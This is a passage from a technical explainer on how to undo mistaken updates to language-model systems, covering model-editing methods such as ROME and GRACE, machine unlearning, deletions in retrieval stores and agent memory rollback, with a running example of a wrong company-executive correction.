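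The right test questions also depend on whether the claim is exact restoration or behavioural reversal. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) looks for prompts on which two next words are almost exactly tied. At low temperature, a tiny change in the weights can break such a tie, but it will hardly affect the output when one next word is clearly the most likely. A customer who can't hash a provider's weights could use near-tied prompts to challenge a claim of exact restoration, though a change of hardware or software can also affect the results. These prompts are poor evidence about behavioural reversal, because a model could fail on them and still answer every investor's question as it did in early March.

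### Undoing the latest update or an earlier one

If the wrong update was the most recent one, there are no later updates to preserve, so $S_n^{-n}$ is $S_{n-1}$. For one fixed starting state, restoring the previous copy therefore meets all three goals. A simple "undo" button handles this case, which is the easiest to demonstrate.

After further updates, the operator needs selective undo, which means undoing one update while keeping the others. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) define it for weight edits: the model should behave like the original, unedited model on the facts chosen for reversal and like the edited model on the remaining edited facts.

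Jiang and colleagues' results show why an attempt to undo edits should be compared with both the original model and the edited one. They put 100 facts into GPT-2 XL with ROME and then tried to reverse 50 of them. A crude method that removes all the edits at once matched the original model's next word on 95% of those 50 facts, but matched the edited model's on only 21% of the other 50. Their selective method scored 96% and 74% on the same comparisons, so it still disturbed about a quarter of the edits it was meant to keep.

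Undoing one correction while keeping the others is much simpler when each correction has a part that can be removed separately. In *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026), each edit has its own key. Deleting a key restored the original model's prediction, and the remaining edits kept working.

### Ten updates, and the third was wrong

Suppose the operator made ten weight edits and the third was wrong. Reloading the checkpoint from after the second edit is an exact restoration, but it throws away seven good edits. Making an eleventh edit that points the model back to the old answer is an attempt at behavioural reversal. For counterfactual removal, the operator reloads that same checkpoint and recalculates edits four to ten, because the original calculations started from weights that contained the mistake. The saved test results for those seven edits come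 from the old sequence, so the operator has to run the tests again.

The order of updates matters even more when they are made by training. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied the same removal procedure to one dataset. The resulting damage to the models' scores on school mathematics problems varied by over 20% depending on the order. Removal was usually slowest when the unwanted dataset had come last. Yu and colleagues also proved, for a simplified linear model, that enough steps of such a procedure make two models trained in different orders diverge, so they cannot both match the same retrained model. Their result covers procedures that use only gradients from the unwanted data. An operator who also has the retained data or a suitable checkpoint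 has other options.

### When later updates relied on the mistake

A week after the Osei correction, an employee reads Osei's biography and adds that Velmora's chief executive used to run a port company. Withdrawing the Osei correction leaves this addition in place. Once Calder is entered as chief executive, the assistant may tell investors that she ran the port company.

The definition of counterfactual removal keeps every later update, including the one that added the port company. But nobody would have added the port company if nobody had entered Osei's name. The operator therefore has to decide whether to keep all the later updates as written or only those that someone would still have made. That depends on why each update was made, which no calculation on the weights can determine. The operator can look up the reasons only if the change record lists the earlier updates that each one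 relied on.

### When the mistake has already spread

Other newspapers may have repeated the Osei story, and the operator may have fine-tuned the model on several of those articles. Triantafillou and colleagues distinguish two goals. "Untraining" removes the influence of particular documents, which is counterfactual removal. "Unlearning" removes everything the model learned from the training data about a subject or behaviour. In their illustration, a model learns from stars and circles and then untrains one star and two circles. It still recognises the circles, because many others remain in the data, but no longer recognises the star. Perfectly untraining the first newspaper report could still leave Osei's name in the model, because the model also learned it from the other articles.

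To remove the claim itself, the operator has to find every document that contains it. Triantafillou and colleagues accept that this may be impossible in practice.

Restoring a model's old weights does not remove copies of its answers stored elsewhere. If the serving software stores answers to common questions, investors may keep seeing Osei's name after the operator has restored the old weights bit for bit, so the deployment has not returned to its earlier state even though the model has. The operator can clear that cache. But if another company has collected the wrong answers and trained its own model on them, nothing the operator does to its own weights will change that model.

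### Undoing and deleting

An operator needs old copies to undo a change, but a deletion request may require destroying them. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to erasure in certain circumstances, although what it requires for a trained model depends on the case. Suppose the newspaper report, document D-8841, describes Osei's family, and he asks the operator to erase it. If the operator removes it only from the live store, it remains in the saved evidence and in every store snapshot from 312 onwards. If the operator fine-tuned the model on it, its influence may also remain in later checkpoints.

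Snapshot 311 predates the report, so keeping it causes no conflict. The later snapshots contain the report, but the operator needs them to undo any of the forty later corrections. The operator can discard them and lose those restore points, or rewrite them without the report, but then their old hashes no longer match. If the operator keeps one unchanged and restores it in May, the erased report comes back. To roll back safely, the operator therefore has to repeat every deletion made since the snapshot.

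Repeating a deletion requires a record of what to delete. Abdullah X's system can rerun training after the unwanted text is deleted from its data store, but it keeps the documents' identifiers to mark their places. He warns that an identifier containing personal information may itself breach a deletion policy, and suggests replacing it with a pseudonym that only someone with the key can link to the document.

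A system designed to forget on request may also have to store more information about its training data in the model itself than an ordinary one. Radić and colleagues found that, for a simple learner, ordinary training on $n$ points from $N$ possible positions keeps about $\log(N/n)$ bits of information about the data. A model that can later remove any $m$ of those points without outside records must hold an amount that grows at least in proportion to $m\log(N/n)$. In some cases, that is as much information as the entire dataset contains.

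### Testing a claim that a change was undone

Anyone reading that a method "reverses" an update should ask which kind of undo its developers showed, and on what evidence.

| Claim | What to compare the result with | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact restoration | The saved state from before the update | Matching hashes for every part that affects answers, plus the optimiser's state if training will continue |
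| Behavioural reversal | Saved answers from before the update | The questions, how someone chose them, and every answer that differs |
| Counterfactual removal | The result of a named procedure run without the update | A match with that result, or a proof that limits the difference |

For selective undo, the evidence must also cover the updates that were meant to survive and questions unrelated to any update. Jiang and colleagues' 96% and 74% are evidence that behaviour was partly reversed, as measured on the next word, but they do not measure whether the old weights were restored. Abdullah X's matching hashes are evidence of an exact match with one declared counterfactual, which would have been different under another rule for filling the gaps in the batches.

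## Removing an entry from a retrieval store or an edit memory

Deleting an entry from a retrieval store or an edit memory usually restores the model's old answers if the entry is recent and nothing else depends on it, because the model's original weights never changed. Deletion is less reliable once software has copied the entry, rewritten other entries because of it, or merged it with its neighbours.

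### Versions, dates and snapshots

Deleting the Osei report is the crudest way to withdraw it. If the store keeps document versions, an operator can instead add a new version marked "withdrawn". Searches then skip the report, but reviewers can still read it.

Validity dates help with facts that were once true. Helen Marsh ran Velmora until March, so a passage naming her can still answer a question about last year, but not one about today. A full history needs both the dates when a fact was true and the dates when the store listed it as true. Osei never held the job, so he has only the second kind. The store listed him as chief executive from 12 March until the filing arrived three weeks later, and an investor who complains about an answer from 20 March needs to know that.

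A snapshot copies the whole store and its index at one moment. Going back to snapshot 311 is an exact restoration of the store, but it loses the forty later corrections. To keep them, the operator can rebuild the index from today's documents without the report. The result is counterfactual removal only if the software splits the documents and computes their vectors as it did before. If the operator has since changed the network that computes the vectors, the search may return different passages for questions unrelated to Velmora.

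### What a deletion leaves behind

Rebuilding an index takes time, so many vector databases avoid doing it for each deletion. HNSW, a common type of index, links each vector to some of its near neighbours, and a search follows these links towards the question's vector. Removing a vector would break links that other searches use. As *Curator* (2024) explains, the index usually just marks the vector as deleted and leaves it out of later results. The vector's values remain stored until a new vector overwrites them.

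In *Ghost Vectors*, Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026) checked what remained on disk after records were deleted. They put 5,000 Wikipedia records into ChromaDB, a vector database, and deleted 500 of them through its normal interface. Queries no longer returned those records, but the folder stayed the same size, and the researchers recovered all 500 vectors almost unchanged from the index file. The HNSW index they tested in FAISS, a search library, has no delete function. Their evidence for a third system, Weaviate, is indirect because they couldn't read its file format, but its disk use grew from 52.5 to 55.4 megabytes after the deletions.

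A vector can reveal a good deal about the text it came from. Chakraborttii and colleagues recovered 25.5% of the personal names and 46.4% of the places from the deleted vectors of 98 biographies of living people. They recovered almost no text from the vectors of real intensive-care notes, which were written in a shorthand unfamiliar to their reconstruction model.

A marked vector is usually good enough for an operator who only wants the assistant to stop using the Osei report, but it doesn't satisfy a request from Osei for erasure. Backups of the index may also hold the same vector for months. Marking has a small effect on behaviour too, because searches still pass through the marked vectors. Chakraborttii and colleagues report that this makes live search results worse, so an index with a deleted report may not return quite the same passages as one that never contained it.

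Their remedy is to encrypt the vectors and destroy the key when a deletion request arrives, then sign a record of the event. This took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records and reduced the recovery of personal details to zero in their tests. However, the key must be unrecoverable, and ordinary deletion in SQLite, the database that might hold it, leaves key material recoverable on the disk. Destroying the key also prevents the operator from restoring the entry from that copy, so it suits erasure requests but not corrections that might be mistaken.

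Other copies exist outside the index. Suppose a second newspaper reprinted the Osei story, a language model wrote a company profile of Velmora from several articles, and the store includes a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) in which a link labelled "chief executive" joins Velmora to Osei. Deleting document D-8841 changes none of these, nor any answers the serving software has cached. Comparing hashes will find an exact reprint but not a reworded one. The profile is harder to repair because it blends the report with sources that are still good, so the operator has to rewrite it from the remaining documents.

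To find everything that needs repair, the operator needs a record of which documents went into each summary, graph link and cached answer. Searching the store for "Osei" would miss a sentence such as "Velmora's new chief executive used to run a port company", which came from his biography but doesn't name him.

### When a new document rewrites old entries

Some retrieval systems deliberately change existing entries. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ERASE, which does this to deal with outdated passages. Its store holds short factual sentences, each with the dates when the system judged it true or false.

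When an article arrives, ERASE retrieves the stored facts most similar to it. A language model then classifies each fact as supported, contradicted or unaffected by the article. The model tries to rewrite each contradicted fact to make it true, using the article and the retrieved facts that still hold. A successful rewrite replaces the old sentence and its history. If no rewrite is possible, ERASE keeps the sentence and records that it is now false. Finally, the model extracts new facts from the article and adds them to the store.

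ERASE makes the store more consistent. Li and colleagues tested it on 1,149 news articles about facts that had changed, including who ran particular companies. By the last article, it was 13 percentage points more accurate than ordinary retrieval with Mixtral 8x7B and about 6 points more accurate with Llama 3 8B.

ERASE did not help much with changes that follow only by implication. In one set of invented conversations, a person might mention a new job without saying which colleagues they had gained or lost. On questions whose answers had changed once in this way, ERASE scored 20% with Mixtral and 27% with Llama, against 21% and 22% for ordinary retrieval. The search often failed to find the dependent facts, and the models struggled to work out the consequences.

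Rewriting makes a wrong document much harder to withdraw. The table shows what could happen to an ERASE store that received the Osei report.

| Fact before the report | After the report | After the operator deletes the report and the facts extracted from it |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Marsh is chief executive of Velmora Freight | Rewritten: Daniel Osei is chief executive of Velmora Freight | The Osei sentence remains |
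| Helen Marsh works at Velmora Freight | Same sentence, with "false" added to its history | Still "false" |
| None | New: Velmora's board appointed Daniel Osei in March | Gone |

Osei's name remains because ERASE also wrote it into an older entry. That entry's history now starts on 12 March and no longer includes the sentence about Marsh. The store doesn't contain a log of the rewrite, so to reverse it the operator needs a separate one with the old sentence and its history, the new sentence, the article that prompted the change and the other facts the model used. Such a log should be easy to keep, since Li and colleagues note that a person can examine every operation as it happens.

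Even with the log, an operator who puts the old sentence back would also overwrite any revision made to the same entry because of a later article. It is safer to restore the store to its state before the Osei report and run the forty later documents through ERASE again, which takes several language model calls per document.

ERASE might replace Osei's name after processing Velmora's filing, without any undo, but only in the facts its search returns. Li and colleagues also warn that a false document spreads through the store the same way a true one does, and that the model's own mistakes could build up over tens of thousands of edits.

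### Rolling back an assistant's whole memory

An agent that carries out tasks over many sessions often keeps notes about its user in a searchable memory. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) adds version control to such a memory in Google's open-source Agent Development Kit. Each time the agent writes to this memory, ChronoMem logs the change and saves a snapshot of the entire memory. A rollback loads an earlier snapshot and deletes the later versions, so the agent can read only what the memory held at that point.

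The user can ask for a version in ordinary words, such as the one from before a conversation about Paris. ChronoMem searches short descriptions of what changed in each version, once by keyword and once by vector. It then scores each version $v$ by its rank in the two lists:

$$\text{score}(v) = \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}_{\text{keyword}}(v)} + \frac{1}{60 + \text{rank}_{\text{vector}}(v)}$$

A version ranked second in both lists scores 0.0323, while one ranked first in one list and fourth in the other scores 0.0320. A stronger model then reorders the highest-scoring candidates.

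Choosing the version was the weak step. On LoCoMo, a collection of very long conversations, ChronoMem chose the right version 20.5% of the time. On MemoryAgentBench, a second test, Su and colleagues report 33.4% in their results table and 39.4% in their text. These scores were higher than those of the simpler search methods they tried, but a rollback to the wrong version also deletes every version after it. An engineer might be able to rebuild those from the log, but it would be wiser to use a version number, which ChronoMem also accepts, or to confirm the choice with the user first.

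To test the restored memory, the researchers gave an agent a whole conversation, requested a rollback, and then asked it questions about the earlier state. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the agent's model. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one.

| Method | LoCoMo, F1 (%) | MemoryAgentBench, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to answer as if rolled back | 2.3 | 0.8 |
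| The same instruction, with the full history in the prompt | 19.3 | 21.3 |
| Vector search for relevant items, without restoring a version | 28.9 | 35.5 |
| ChronoMem | 36.1 | 53.8 |

Telling a model to disregard what it had since learned worked badly, even when the earlier facts were in its prompt. ChronoMem gave the right answer more often than it chose the right version, presumably because neighbouring versions differ by only one write and often contain the same answer.

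ChronoMem doesn't offer selective undo. If the Velmora corrections were in an agent's memory, returning to the state before the Osei report would also remove the forty later corrections. Google's Vertex AI service keeps separate revisions of each memory entry, so an operator can restore one entry by its revision number, but this leaves related entries unchanged. ChronoMem restores its own memory before updating any separate search index, and its designers describe that update as best-effort. If it fails, searches could still return withdrawn entries. A rollback also doesn't reverse anything the agent did elsewhere, such as sending an email that named Osei.

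### Deleting an entry from SERAC, GRACE or SoLA

An edit memory uses a matching rule to determine whether a stored correction applies to a question. The answers restored by deleting an entry therefore depend on both the entry and the matching rule.

In SERAC, the memory of written corrections introduced earlier, a classifier compares the incoming question $x$ with each stored correction $z_i$ and estimates the probability $g(z_i, x)$ that the correction applies. If $z^*$ is the correction with the highest probability, the system's answer is

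$$f(x) = \begin{cases} h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5 \\ f_{\text{base}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $h$ is the small second model and $f_{\text{base}}$ is the original one. Each probability depends only on the question and one correction, so no entry changes another. Mitchell and colleagues point out that adding corrections one by one gives the same system as adding them all together. It follows that deleting the Osei entry leaves exactly the memory that would exist if nobody had added it. This is counterfactual removal without any recalculation, and an empty memory gives back the original model's answers. The guarantee would fail only if the operator had meanwhile retrained the classifier or the second model on the Osei correction.

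GRACE applies an entry to questions that fall within its radius, so deleting an isolated entry means the original model answers those questions again. But GRACE also adjusts existing entries as it adds new ones, and deleting a new entry doesn't reverse those adjustments.

Suppose the operator records that Velmora has moved its head office to Rotterdam, and later that Castell Lines, an invented competitor, has moved there too. If the questions about the two head offices have similar vectors, GRACE widens the first entry to cover both, because the answers match. If the Velmora move turns out to be false, deleting the entry also removes the true correction about Castell.

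When two neighbouring entries have different answers, deleting one can also leave the other with too small a radius. Suppose the entry for Castell's chief executive has a radius of 1, and the operator adds an entry for the Osei question, 1.2 away, which also starts with a radius of 1. The two areas would overlap, so GRACE sets both radii to half the distance, 0.6. If the operator then deletes the Osei entry, Castell's radius stays at 0.6. A reworded question about Castell at distance 0.8 used to trigger the right correction but now gets the model's outdated answer. The operator can repair this only with a record of the old radius.

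One correction can also occupy several entries. *Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (Rizwan, Rosati and colleagues, 2024) reports that GRACE needed 1,682 entries for 300 corrections in one dataset because it stores reworded questions as well. Deleting one of a correction's entries would leave the others active.

SoLA, the system in *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA*, avoids these adjustments by never changing an entry after creating it. For each edit, it trains a separate LoRA module, freezes it, and stores a key for it, which is the model's internal vector for the last token of the question. When a new question arrives, SoLA finds the nearest key and switches on its module if the distance is below 0.01. Once the operator deletes the key, the module stays off, and the original weights handle the question alone unless another key lies within 0.01. If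 an edit covered several example questions, SoLA stored a key for each, and the operator has to delete them all. Deleting the keys doesn't delete the trained module from storage.

The rollback evidence for SoLA is a table of five questions. The researchers deleted the keys for four, and in each case the model returned to its original answer. For example, the model dated the 2015 Bahrain Grand Prix to 6 April 2017 before the edit, to the correct 19 April 2015 after it, and to 6 April 2017 again after the deletion. The fifth question kept its key and its corrected answer. This is very little evidence, because a method that failed a third of the time would still pass all four tests about 20% of the time, and the table includes no reworded questions. The design is a better reason to believe that deleting a key undoes the edit, because with the original weights frozen and no module switched on,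 the model performs the same calculation as before the edit.

The paper also wrongly presents SoLA as the first method to achieve this kind of rollback. Hartvigsen and colleagues had already written that GRACE's edits "can easily be undone without impacting the model", although merged entries make that claim too optimistic. SERAC's matching rule also allows clean removal, though Mitchell and colleagues didn't run a deletion experiment. Other researchers had reversed edits placed in the prompt. Rizwan and colleagues designed an edit memory, PENME, with one entry per correction, and named easier removal as an advantage. SoLA's narrower contribution is to give each edit a trained module and a fixed key, so that removing one edit doesn't disturb the rest.

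### Why shared modules are hard to separate

*MELO* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) also uses LoRA modules, but it trains one for each batch of corrections. It groups the keys into clusters, each centred on the average of its keys. If a question falls within a cluster's radius, MELO finds the nearest key in that cluster and switches on the module linked to it.

If the operator entered the Osei correction and the forty others as one batch, all 41 share a module. Deleting the module removes every correction, but deleting only the Osei key leaves his name trained into the module, which the other forty still use.

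Deleting a correction from a cluster can cause problems even when each correction has its own module. For example, a cluster with centre 2 and radius 2 might contain three keys on a line, at 0, 2 and 4. If the operator deletes the key at 4 and leaves the centre where it is, a question at 3.8 still falls inside the cluster, and MELO now matches it to the key at 2. MELO groups corrections that have the same answer, so that key's module may well produce the answer the operator has withdrawn. If the operator instead moves the centre to the new average, 1, and keeps the same radius, a question at −0.5 that used to go to the original model now triggers a correction.

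When a new correction conflicts with a nearby cluster, MELO shrinks the cluster and drops any earlier corrections left outside it. Deleting the new correction doesn't bring them back, so the operator would have to restore a copy of the memory from before that correction and add the later corrections again.

SoLA's developers measured a related problem on United States Supreme Court documents. When MELO's centres moved more often during editing, it later retrieved a different module from the one it had assigned more often, and its accuracy fell. They didn't test deletion. In their main comparison on the same documents, MELO's average accuracy was still 94%, compared with 96% for SoLA, so moving centres are a greater problem for undoing edits than for making them.

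### Which questions an entry will capture

A reviewer can read every correction in SERAC's memory and still not know which questions will trigger each one. In a question-answering test, its classifier recognised 85.5% of the difficult questions that a correction should have covered. In a fact-checking test, SERAC correctly applied no correction to 70.6% of the claims that resembled a correction but fell outside its scope, and wrongly applied one to the rest.

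Shared wording is one cause of such errors. Rizwan and colleagues give the example of correcting a model's answer to "The twin city of Pittsburgh is". The model's internal vector for that prompt is often closer to the vector for "The twin city of Portsmouth is" than to the one for "Pittsburgh is a twin city of", which asks for the same fact. When this happens, no single radius around the correction can include the rewording and exclude the unrelated prompt. PENME trains a small network to move rewordings closer to the correction and unrelated prompts further away, and sets a separate threshold for each entry. Those thresholds still depend on the sample rewordings that someone supplied.

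An engineer chooses the radius, and how much it covers depends on how the software measures distance. *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026) used GRACE with a starting radius of 1.0 and cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors. Under the usual definition of cosine distance, that radius covers every vector at less than a right angle to the key. A reviewer who saw only "radius 1.0" in a list of entries would have little idea how much it covered.

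The set of inputs an entry affects can also change after the operator creates it. Hartvigsen and colleagues ran a fixed set of test questions through GRACE after every new edit and recorded which entry, if any, each question matched. Some entries matched about the same number of questions throughout, while the number for others varied widely.

Testing is therefore the only way to learn what an entry does. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends including questions that share an edit's words but ask for something else, such as "Who is chief executive of Castell Lines?" for the Osei correction. The answer log records which entry fired, so before deleting the Osei entry, the operator can list every question that triggered it, including any about other companies, and put them to the system again afterwards. The original model may then answer some of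 them, while others may trigger the next closest entry.

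## Undoing a weight edit when a record was kept

A weight edit changes the model's original weights. An operator with a good record can try to undo it in three ways: reload the checkpoint saved before the edit, subtract the saved delta (the weights after the edit minus the weights before it), or make a second edit to restore the model's old answer. These can give nearly the same result immediately after an edit, but they don't after further edits, and the formula behind ROME shows why.

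### How ROME calculates the change

ROME treats one of the model's matrices, $W$, as a lookup table. The Osei edit needs a key $k$, the input vector that stands for "Velmora Freight", and a value $v$, the output vector that makes the model produce Osei's name.

To find the key, ROME runs the model on a set of short random texts that end in the company's name. It averages the vectors that reach $W$ at the name's last token. To find the value, it tries out different output vectors at that point and adjusts them until the model completes a sentence about Velmora's chief executive with "Daniel Osei". A penalty discourages it from changing what the model predicts after "Velmora Freight is a". No weight changes during this search. The edit itself is a single calculation:

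$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

$W'$ is the edited matrix. $Wk$ is the old matrix's output for the key $k$, so $v - Wk$ is the shift the edit has to produce. The symbol $^{\top}$ turns a column of numbers into a row. $C$ describes which directions are common among the keys in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimate it once from a sample of Wikipedia, as $C = KK^{\top}$, where each column of $K$ is a key from that sample. $C^{-1}$ is the inverse of $C$.

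The formula comes from a standard least-squares problem. ROME chooses the matrix $W'$ that sends $k$ to $v$ with the smallest total squared change in the outputs for the sampled keys. The solution is $W' = W + \Lambda(C^{-1}k)^{\top}$, where the requirement that $W'k = v$ determines the column vector $\Lambda$.

The effect on any other input $x$ is easier to see if the formula is rearranged:

$$W'x = Wx + \alpha(x)\,(v - Wk), \qquad \alpha(x) = \frac{k^{\top}C^{-1}x}{k^{\top}C^{-1}k}$$

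The number $\alpha(x)$ is the share of the shift that $x$ receives. It equals 1 for the key and 0 for an input that has no overlap with the key in this sense. Most inputs receive some of the shift, so an edit about Velmora can affect an answer about another company.

### How much the operator has to store

The change in the formula is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) points out that these two vectors are enough to record the whole update. In GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, the edited matrix has 1,600 rows and 6,400 columns, or about 10.2 million weights, but the two vectors contain only 8,000 numbers in total. At two bytes per number, the vectors take up 16 kilobytes, compared with about 20 megabytes for a copy of the matrix and 3 gigabytes for the whole checkpoint.

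An operator can subtract an edit using the delta alone, but it is worth saving the key $k$ and value $v$ too, because they let the operator make the same edit again from different starting weights without repeating the search.

### An example with two edits

Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the difficulty. Suppose $C$ and the original $W$ are both the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it is. Edit 1 is the Osei correction, with key $(1,0)$ and value $(0,1)$. The old output for this key is $(1,0)$, so the shift is $(-1,1)$:

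$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Edit 2 is a later correction about another company, with key $(1,1)$ and value $(2,2)$. $W_1$ sends that key to $(0,2)$, so edit 2 has to add $(2,0)$:

$$W_2 = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

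Then the company filing arrives, and the operator wants to remove edit 1 and keep edit 2.

| What the operator does | Rows of the resulting matrix | Output for edit 1's key (1,0) | Output for edit 2's key (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Reloads the checkpoint from before edit 1 | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Subtracts edit 1's delta | (2, 1) and (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (3, 1) |
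| Makes a new edit sending (1,0) back to (1,0) | (1, 1) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Reloads that checkpoint and makes edit 2 again | (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | (2, 2) |

Reloading restores the original matrix exactly but loses edit 2. Subtracting edit 1's delta breaks edit 2, whose key now gives $(3,1)$ instead of $(2,2)$, because edit 2 added only the change still needed after edit 1. The new edit restores the old output for Velmora's key but also disturbs edit 2, though less than subtraction does.

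Only the last row shows counterfactual removal. It doesn't send $(1,0)$ back to $(1,0)$, because edit 2 would have moved that output anyway. An operator who checked only whether the old answer had returned would choose the new edit over the correct result.

### When subtraction is safe

Subtracting edit 1's delta changes the output for edit 2's key by $-\alpha_1(k_2)(v_1 - Wk_1)$, where $\alpha_1$ is the share calculated with edit 1's key. If edit 1 did anything at all, this is zero only when

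$$k_1^{\top}C^{-1}k_2 = 0$$

Two keys that meet this condition are orthogonal under $C^{-1}$. In that case edit 1 did not shift the output for edit 2's key, so the operator would have calculated the same change for edit 2 without it, and subtracting edit 1 gives exactly the counterfactual matrix. In the example the share is 1, so subtraction removes the whole shift from edit 2's output, which becomes $(2,2) - (-1,1) = (3,1)$. If edit 2's key had been $(0,1)$, the share would have been 0 and subtraction would have worked.

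By the same reasoning, subtraction is exact for the forty later corrections if the Osei key is orthogonal to all of their keys. With the keys on file, the operator can calculate all forty shares beforehand and see which corrections are at risk. Corrections about the same company are the worst case, because the key depends on the subject, not the fact being edited. Edits to Velmora's chief executive and head office would have almost the same key, so subtracting one would shift the other by nearly the full amount.

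Unlike the two-number example, ROME finds each value by running the whole model, including any edits already in it. The $v$ for a later correction might therefore have been slightly different without the Osei edit. Rerunning ROME for the later corrections, starting from the checkpoint before the Osei edit, removes this influence. Reusing their saved keys and values is faster but may carry over a trace of the Osei edit.

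### Why subtraction may miss by a few bits

Because weights are stored with limited precision, subtracting a recorded delta may not restore the original weights exactly, even if no later edits were made. For example, in a format that keeps three significant digits, adding a change of 4.56 to a weight of 0.123 gives 4.683, which the computer rounds to 4.68. Subtracting 4.56 then gives 0.12 instead of 0.123.

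Common formats for model weights have limited precision, so adding a delta and later subtracting it can leave rounding errors. Among 16-bit formats, fp16 keeps about three significant decimal digits and bf16 keeps fewer. The restored weights will usually be very close to the old ones, but their hash will not match the one in the change record. To restore the weights exactly, the operator needs a saved copy of the original matrix, or has to keep the original weights untouched and apply the delta each time the model loads.

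### Reversing an edit with a second edit

Reversing an edit with a second edit requires only a record of the model's previous answer, not a saved checkpoint or delta. According to the formula, the second edit would restore the matrix exactly if it used the same key, directly followed the first edit and had the exact old output $Wk$ as its target.

However, ROME searches afresh for a value that makes the old answer likely, rather than targeting the old output $Wk$, and many values meet that condition. If the search ends at $v'$, the output for every input $x$ remains shifted by $\alpha(x)(v' - Wk)$. The old answer can therefore return while the matrix and its outputs for neighbouring inputs are still slightly different from the originals.

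Caddeo and colleagues tested this approach on GPT-2 XL and on GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights. They took cases from CounterFact, a dataset of true facts paired with false replacements. In one case, they edited the model to give English instead of French as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux. After each edit, they tried to undo it by running the same method with the two answers swapped, without restoring any saved weights. They measured the result and reset the model before the next case.

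Besides ROME, they tested MEMIT, the batch-editing method, and FT-L, which fine-tunes part of a single layer. Their tables give scores after the edit and after the rollback but not for the unedited model, so for comparison the table below includes figures from Meng and colleagues, who measured unedited models on larger samples from the same dataset. All figures are the percentage of prompts on which the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one. The "neighbours" are other subjects with the same true answer, such as other native French speakers.

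| Method and model | Main prompt, unedited | Main prompt, after rollback | Neighbours, unedited | Neighbours, after edit | Neighbours, after rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 77.8 | 99.9 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 78.4 |
| ROME, GPT-J | 83.7 | 99.9 | 83.0 | 79.0 | 83.9 |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 77.8 | 98.9 | 78.1 | 77.0 | 78.4 |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 83.7 | 99.7 | 83.0 | 81.3 | 83.5 |
| FT-L, GPT-J | 83.7 | 100 | 83.0 | 10.2 | 99.3 |

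After ROME's rollback, both models preferred the true answer to the edited one in 99.9% of cases, but the unedited models had done so in only about 78% and 84%. In roughly a fifth of cases, then, the rollback probably acted as a new edit, making the model favour an answer it hadn't favoured originally and leaving its behaviour different from how it started. The score also compares only two candidate answers, so a model could prefer Marsh to Osei and still name somebody else.

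Caddeo and colleagues conclude that the neighbouring facts were only partly restored. The averages for ROME and MEMIT are about level with those of the unedited models, which also got around a fifth of these prompts wrong. But the samples differ, and averages don't show how many individual prompts got their old answers back.

The FT-L results show that a high score can be misleading. After the edit, the model got only 10% of neighbours right, because it preferred the new answer for nearly everyone. After the rollback it got 99% right, far more than the unedited model had. The neighbours all share the old answer, so a model that answered "French" for any subject would score very well. Caddeo and colleagues didn't test subjects with a different answer, such as native speakers of German, which would have exposed such a model.

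They also ran FT-L without limiting how far each weight could move, and left out 141 of 1,000 cases because the computer ran out of memory. Meng and colleagues got almost the same neighbour score, 10.3%, when they fine-tuned one layer of GPT-J without a limit, but 78.6% with one. The damage is therefore weak evidence of what more careful fine-tuning would do.

### Rare collapses

Caddeo and colleagues also measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text. It hardly changed for most ROME edits. After rollback, the median was 0.01% above the unedited level on GPT-2 XL and 0.04% above it on GPT-J.

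In four of the 1,000 cases, though, ROME wrecked both models. These edits concerned the twin cities of Chicago and Moscow and the locations of places called Arthur and Bay. Perplexity rose above 1,000 and stayed there after the rollback. For Arthur and Bay, the average perplexity of the two models was even higher after the rollback than after the edit. For Arthur it went from about 28,000 to about 18 million.

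The researchers suggest that geographical facts are risky because many places share the same answers, but they didn't test this explanation, and four cases are too few to establish it. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) proposes a revision of ROME meant to prevent collapse during successive edits, but the rollback experiments used the original version.

MEMIT caused no collapses in these tests, and its largest increase in perplexity after a rollback was 0.5%. FT-L caused none either, but rolling back its edits raised median perplexity from 2% above the unedited level to 8% above it.

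An operator can easily fix a collapse by restoring a saved checkpoint, but may be unable to fix it with a second edit. Even a failure rate of 0.4% is a concern for an operator who makes hundreds of edits, because a single collapse ruins every answer.

Each of these trials made a single edit and then rolled it back. None removed one edit from a series, as the Velmora operator has to do, or one correction from a MEMIT batch. In the two-edit example, which also involved a series of edits, the second edit damaged a correction it should have left alone. Both models are small and old by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to models in use today.

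### Version control for weights

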